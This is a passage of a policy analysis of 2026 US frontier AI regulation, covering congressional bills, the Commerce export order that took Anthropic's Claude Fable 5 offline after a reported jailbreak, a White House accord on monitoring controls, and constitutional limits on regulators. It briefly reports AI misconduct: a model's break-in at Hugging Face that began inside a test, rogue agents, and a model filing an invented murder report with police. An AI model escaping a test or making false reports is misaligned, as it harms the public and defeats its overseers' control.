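Other members proposed narrower or more drastic measures. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry by mid-September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill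 Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The November 3 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Stronger bills followed within weeks. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline of FRONTIER under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not signed on. Also on November 19, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. They released its draft text on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

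### How the three bills differ

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table draws mainly on that paper's comparison.

| | FRONTIER (Trahan) | MONITOR (Schiff) | SAFE (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Licensed independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
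| How the government blocks a model | Emergency order | Refusing approval | Blocking its release, or an emergency order |
| License needed for release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | No, but disclosure and audits when AI helps build AI | No direct limit | Yes, if CAISI requires them |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

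FRONTIER would license the inspectors, whereas MONITOR would license the models. FRONTIER's duties, as the July version set them out, grow with the size of the company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
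- For a developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed organization must assess its work continuously. About five companies are that large.

Fines under the FRONTIER Act could be much heavier than under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke one duty for a year could owe $365 million, about 7% of the lowest revenue in the top tier. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model only after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Officials might struggle to prove that before an accident.

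SAFE is the only one of the three bills that could limit speed directly; the other two concentrate on testing and disclosure. Under SAFE, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing a model. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of three racing companies, extra safety work lowered the risk of catastrophe much further when combined with a common limit on research, of the kind SAFE could impose.

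Most of SAFE's requirements would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would not have to meet them until the summer of 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

SAFE is also the only bipartisan bill of the three, though it has just one Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she praises the bill for leaving her state room to set its own safeguards. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

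Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by early January. Democrats will then need the votes of at least four Republican senators to end debate on most legislation. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats will have. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin judged in early December that there were not quite enough votes for an override.

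### Preemption and the President

Many voters are concerned about AI, so they are not the obstacle to a law. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question combined the two subjects, so some may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers.

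The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state laws explains more. Companies and safety advocates both say they want a federal law, but each on terms the other rejects. The trade group CCIA wants a single national rulebook and claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's own assumptions. Safety advocates want federal rules to be a minimum. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others in asking the Senate to have government set the standards, require independent audits and preserve stronger state laws.

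Few bills would be acceptable to both parties, or in Putnam's terms, their win-sets barely overlap. Obernolte needed months to find one Democrat who would accept preemption, and he did not adopt Trahan's rewrite of the clause, which protected stronger state laws. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, says he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Senate talks between the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were a long way from a deal in October. The parties would still disagree about preemption if China had no AI industry, but rivalry adds to the disagreement, since Trump's order used the race with adversaries as a reason to override the states.

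Trump's opposition also matters, although he has not had to veto a frontier AI bill because none has reached the floor of either chamber. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that after several company leaders called for a slower pace in September, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". AP gives two reasons for his attitude, that he considers the industry critical for global competition and that he thinks it drives the stock market. The second reason would remain if the rivalry with China ended.

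Some Republicans in Congress are less opposed to regulating frontier AI than Trump is. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for FRONTIER, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But Republicans who might vote for a moderate bill have less reason to work on it if the President dislikes it.

### Money, committees and the calendar

Companies have spent heavily on the politics of AI. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI laws and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safety rules. If Leading the Future's donors wanted a Congress hostile to regulation, they did not get one. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote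 SB 1047 and SB 53, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan who wants to ban superintelligence.

Money may influence the content of bills more than it influences elections. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Amodei's proposals of November 30 were considerably stricter and would let the government block unsafe models. The episode fits the Il Foglio columnist's suspicion that companies want rules that suit them. But lobbying does not explain the absence of any law well, because some binding rules would not burden the largest companies much. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told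 an industry conference in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

The industry also loses some of its fights. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May, and he signed it.

Committee rules slowed the House down. The June draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight committees would have had a claim on it, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bills sent to the Science Committee passed it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing in November. A single AI committee might be quicker, but some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions,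 according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

The congressional calendar added to the delay. Irwin (2026) complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess until September 14 while reports of rogue AI agents accumulated over the summer. The House had only that week to act before leaving until after the midterms, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

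Congress can move faster when enough members agree. In September, senators introduced a bill on energy permits and the cost of supplying data centers, and by November 9 the Senate had voted 73 to 25 to advance it. Committee rules and recesses can explain why no law followed the Hugging Face break-in within a few months, but not why House leaders left finished committee bills waiting. That delay probably reflects the disagreement over preemption and the President's dislike of regulation.

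### Would regulation cost the American lead?

Concern about China does influence Congress, but sometimes in favor of regulation. Members of both parties want to tighten controls on selling AI chips to China, and in November Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions to the annual defense bill. In this case, the rivalry is a reason to restrict American companies, including Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

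The administration has been less consistent. In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. Officials were willing to risk the lead for other goals, but they may still have been sincere about the race, since supporters of such sales say that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

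Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments use talk of a race to avoid regulating. He calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety rules in the hope of dominating AI. He thinks the sacrifice buys very little:

- Leads in AI do not last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
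- Regulation need not slow innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.
- Weaker rules make a country less safe, since they make it easier for others to obtain biological weapons and more likely that someone deploys a system nobody can control.

In his view the belief survives because it serves technology companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. Nvidia's success in winning permission for its exports gives this some support, since the China argument was a reason to refuse. But motives are hard to prove, and a self-serving motive would not make the argument false. His point about short-lived leads can also be used against him, because if the United States is only slightly ahead, even a brief delay could put it behind.

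Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety rules under discussion in late 2025 would reduce the American lead by about 1–2%. He treats the rules as an added expense for American developers, mainly for paperwork and testing, and compares it with their tenfold advantage in computing power. If the rules made training 2% more expensive, the same budget would buy about 2% less computing power, and the advantage would shrink from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If the lead is one to two years, losing 1–2% of it would mean losing between four days and two weeks.

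The estimate seems reasonable for disclosure laws like SB 53 but not for a rule that makes developers wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's November proposal, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. A single 90-day wait would use up 12–25% of a one- to two-year lead. Four would take about a year, the whole lead at the lower estimate. Even the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic says it imposed on its own next model would use up at least 6–12%.

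Waiting could set a company back even further if AI begins to do most of the research on its successors. Wiblin thinks this might be possible as early as the summer of 2027, and that progress could then be 2 to 20 times as fast as today. At ten times, a company that waited 90 days would give up about two and a half years of progress at the current pace. If a Chinese developer reached the same stage during that time and did not wait, it could overtake the American companies before they resumed. This is the strongest form of the China argument, and a legislator could accept it and still support disclosure, audits and emergency powers, which take little time.

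The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed while American ones waited, but they would probably slow down too, because some of their progress comes from copying American models. The follower does the same in Gan's example of a leader that halts alone. American companies could also use the wait for work that the rule allowed. SAFE lets CAISI decide whether to demand limits on growth, so officials could relax them if Chinese developers came close. That flexibility would reduce the danger of falling behind, but it would also give companies a reason to cite China whenever they wanted a looser limit.

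## The 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and federal review of new models

While Congress argued over preemption, the Trump administration used powers it already had. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone within hours. Officials then asked OpenAI to delay a release, wrote an unpublished review framework, and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

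### The withdrawn draft and Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration then began work on reviewing new models, and officials drafted an executive order that would have asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when it postponed the event (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump pulled the draft on May 21, reportedly because he thought it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026).

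Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had leaked in May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists two notable changes. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary gained a consulting role. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, so lobbying may explain the shorter period just as well as fear of China does. Either way, the order kept the review despite the China argument.

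The text of the order, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
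3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Developers do not have to take part, and under Section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The tests also cover only hacking, one of the four dangers Amodei wants a regulator to test for. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

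### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the more capable Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse. Only selected customers could use Mythos 5. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models for all customers and kept its older models running.

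The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Both describe a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had reportedly found in Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

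Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

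Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, since renamed CAISSI.

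Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the jailbreak and agreed to work with the government on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

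### How a letter to one company works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department normally sets these requirements in public rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular transaction now requires a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Kessler said these letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license decisions require, according to S&P Global (2026).

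The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Rozenshtein, a law professor, adds that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

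The order restricted access by foreigners, but it also stopped service to Americans because of how export law defines an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreigner here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a French engineer working in California on a temporary visa would count. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, especially the many who reach its models through other companies' products. Under the letter, Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, so the only safe course at short notice was to turn the models off for everyone.

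The law probably does not reach this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never receives the model, only its answers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using. But experts can sometimes work out the source code of compiled software, and the rules still do not treat compiled software as a deemed export.

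The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, at least for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued on June 23, partly on free speech grounds, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied and negotiated, so the department got most of what it wanted without defending its reading of the law.

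### What the government did next

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called the change "bad news" on social media. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access process should become the long-term default.

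Accounts differ on how much control officials had over which partners got access. CNN described the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. The government's role was clearer for Mythos 5, because Lutnick's June 26 letter listed the organizations that could use it.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order required, but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. It was also unclear whether developers could still share their models with other governments, which could affect testing institutes outside the United States.

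On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- technical controls that watch models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
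- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors

The companies said only that it might make sense for Congress to make these promises law "over time". They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. In its first instruction, on October 10, it told companies to report incidents involving rogue AI agents immediately or face consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of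 its models reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police. The company had taken more than two months to tell the police what happened.

The Force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no one has explained how officials would check compliance or punish a company that stayed silent. California's SB 53 does back its reporting duty with fines, but it defines an incident so narrowly that it would probably leave out a false murder report that hurt nobody.

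CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the Force and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, has said that officials should be able to verify the companies' claims themselves, which would make the audits more credible. For now, a company that missed the dates would mainly risk the government's displeasure.

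### Whether this is licensing in practice

The Commerce letter required a license, but only for foreign access to two models, one of which was already on public sale. The later measures lack either legal force or a stated penalty.

| | Binding? | What it covers | Penalty | Terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter, June 12 | Yes | Foreign access to two Anthropic models | Criminal and civil | Only after Bloomberg published the letter |
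| August framework | No | Government testing before release | None known | No |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls and audits | None | Yes |
| Force's instruction, October 10 | Unclear | Incidents involving rogue agents | None specified | Yes |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Officials now help decide which models meet the standard, who gets them early and when the public can have them. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to refuse a request. Kessler came close to confirming this when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. He replied that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow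 the path in the June order.

The administration's answer is section 3(c), which explicitly states that the order created no licensing requirement. The Commerce letter is legally compatible with that clause, although the think tank calls it a stark contradiction. The clause limits only its own section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The government can therefore keep calling its review voluntary while retaining export controls as a separate threat.

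"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what OpenAI faced in June, but it overstates how settled the system is. A licensing law requires a company to apply and the government to answer. Under the current arrangement, a developer can still release a model without asking, and the government must then decide whether to use a legally doubtful power against it. The evidence for a general system is one order to Anthropic, one request to OpenAI and a framework that few people have read.

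The informal arrangement also lacks useful features that licensing normally has, such as a standard applicants can read and a way to challenge a refusal. Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before the release, and it still lost the product three days later. A penalty encourages care only if careful companies can expect to avoid it. The threat may instead encourage companies to stay on good terms with officials, which would not necessarily make their products safer.

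Suspicion of favoritism makes this worse. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Commerce letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Schiff's MONITOR bill would create such a process.

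Acting against one company also does little to stop a race. In the two-company game, a rule that binds only B leaves A free to go fast and win most of the customers. During the eighteen days Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their models. The request to OpenAI spread the burden a little, but a government that wanted to slow the race would have to apply the same standard to every frontier developer. Anthropic warned that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to all of them would essentially halt new frontier releases.

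### A power that depends on foreign adversaries

The Fable 5 case is strong evidence against the claim that governments cannot restrain their AI companies while competing with China. The rivalry was intense, the administration disliked regulation, and Anthropic was one of the country's leading developers. The government still stopped Anthropic's most important product in an evening, without a new law or a visible accident, and Anthropic added safeguards before the product returned.

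But rivalry worked both for and against regulation. It was reportedly the reason Trump pulled the May draft, and it may have helped shorten the review. Three weeks later it supplied the letter's legal ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Lutnick justified lifting the controls by saying this would strengthen "America's leadership in AI". An official who wants to beat China can argue for withholding a dangerous model from foreigners or for releasing it quickly so that American companies stay ahead.

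If the rivalry faded, Trump would lose his reported reason for pulling the May draft, but Commerce would also lose much of its justification for using its strongest tool. The statute and some grounds for using it would remain. Just Security notes that "is informed" letters can also cover activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, a danger that does not depend on competition with China. Russia and the other listed countries might still count as adversaries. But Commerce would find it harder to argue that a chatbot on general sale threatened national security because foreigners could use it. Companies would have more reason to challenge such a letter in court instead of complying and negotiating.

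Even when rivalry between states is intense, export law is a poor way to protect Americans from an unsafe model. It restricts foreigners' access, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. If companies could check their users' nationality, they could obey the same order and still serve Americans in the United States. Export controls would then not stop an American criminal from using the model to attack an American hospital. Prosecutors could charge the criminal under ordinary hacking laws, which Trump has ordered them to prioritize, but only after the attack. To keep a model off the domestic market, a government would need a domestic law.

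The government also intervened only in who could use finished models, not in the training of new ones. Under Trump's order, the 30 days of testing begin when a model is nearly ready to share, and the developer can work on its successor during them. This weakens Trump's reported objection to the 90-day draft, since a longer review would have delayed sales more than research. The letter to Anthropic may have slowed some research by accident, because it also barred the company's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

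A review before release would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. The accord's controls cover training, but the companies apply them voluntarily and may continue training as fast as they like. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor opposes a broad slowdown because adversaries would keep advancing. The administration therefore still uses the China argument against slowing training, though it had partly set that argument aside for releases.

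## What the US Constitution allows a regulator to do

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5, and the department lifted the order before any court ruled on it. But companies would challenge a permanent regulator in court, and judges would ask who made a rule, whether a statute authorizes it, whether it restricts speech, and whether the government owes anyone compensation. The answers differ for five measures that a regulator might want.

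| Measure | Congress | A state | The President, without a new law | Main legal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Compelled speech, trade secrets |
| Mandatory testing | Yes | Probably | No general power | Searches, fair procedure |
| License to release | Probably, with safeguards | Doubtful | Only for exports | Advance limits on speech |
| License to train | Yes | Only within its borders | No | Whether training is speech |
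| General pause | Yes | Only within its borders | No | Authority, compensation |

Congress is in the strongest position because its power over interstate commerce covers almost any business activity. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power covered even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. A judge would therefore have little doubt that Congress can regulate frontier developers, and would mostly ask whether a particular rule violates individual rights, especially the First Amendment right to free speech.

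### Whether a model is speech

Courts have gone furthest in protecting source code, the instructions that programmers write. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a license to publish a program he had written. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that his code was speech and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

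The government can sometimes regulate computer code even when the First Amendment protects it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed.

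A court could treat a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, the same way. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because nobody can read them for ideas, although researchers do publish and study them.

A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether this would still hold if the company left those choices to an AI tool. A developer that trains a model to follow its principles could claim to be expressing them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Users also have a right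 to receive information, so a court might protect the answers even if no person wrote them.

### Compulsory disclosure

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, but courts are lenient when the law requires only plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to say in certain advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. The information such a rule requires must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the rule must be reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burden the speaker. The Court refused to apply this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when California tried to make pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions.

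California's AB 2013 is an early test for AI. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the law requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish information about their training data, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech, exposes trade secrets and is too vague. A federal judge refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to advance a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. California won this ruling even though the test is stricter than Zauderer's. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute is arguing for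 a more relaxed standard.

Trade secrets are property, and the government must pay for property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing a company's pesticide data if it had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that officials might release it. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, the judge in xAI's case accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but rejected the claim because xAI had described its own too abstractly. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing. xAI would therefore have to explain why it could not do the same. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. LawAI calls such provisions a safety valve, though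 they may also defeat some of the purpose of disclosure.

SB 53 is more open to challenge where it requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, because that involves judgment as well as fact. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because it forced them to give opinions on a disputed subject. California could answer that the danger of a model helping to build a biological weapon is a question of product safety, not of opinion about what children should read. The argument seems strong, particularly because each company chooses its own methods, but no appeals court has ruled on it.

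### State laws that reach other states

Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden trade far more than the local benefit justifies. The main recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, and almost all the pork sold there comes from other states. Producers complained that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, holding that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies operate in other states.

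SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act look at least as safe as California's pork law, since both treat local and outside companies alike. But Trump's December 2025 order listed interference with interstate commerce as one ground on which the Justice Department could challenge state AI laws. A state licensing law for training would be much harder to defend if it covered data centers in other states, because the pork law covered only meat sold in California.

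The department's first concrete action was to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser*. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reports that xAI filed the suit on April 9, 2026, calling the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination an attempt to build the state's "preferred views" into AI systems. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) notes that the department had joined by the start of May. The case set no precedent because Colorado weakened its law before a judge ruled.

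xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

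More suits may follow. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the work of its earlier AI task force and coordinates its civil suits (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). So far, neither xAI nor the department has persuaded a judge to block the laws in California, Colorado or Minnesota.

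### Mandatory testing

A test that does not decide whether a model may be sold does not restrain speech, so legal disputes would be about the regulator's access to models and its procedures. The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not ask a neutral official to review the demand before facing a penalty. Businesses in a few heavily regulated industries, such as firearms sales and mining, have less protection. An AI law could easily satisfy *Patel* by letting a developer object to a judge before it had to hand over a model.

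The bipartisan SAFE bill would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. But it said the government may usually make inspections a condition of a license or similar benefit if they are related to the risk the activity poses. Inspections of a dangerous product would probably fall within that exception.

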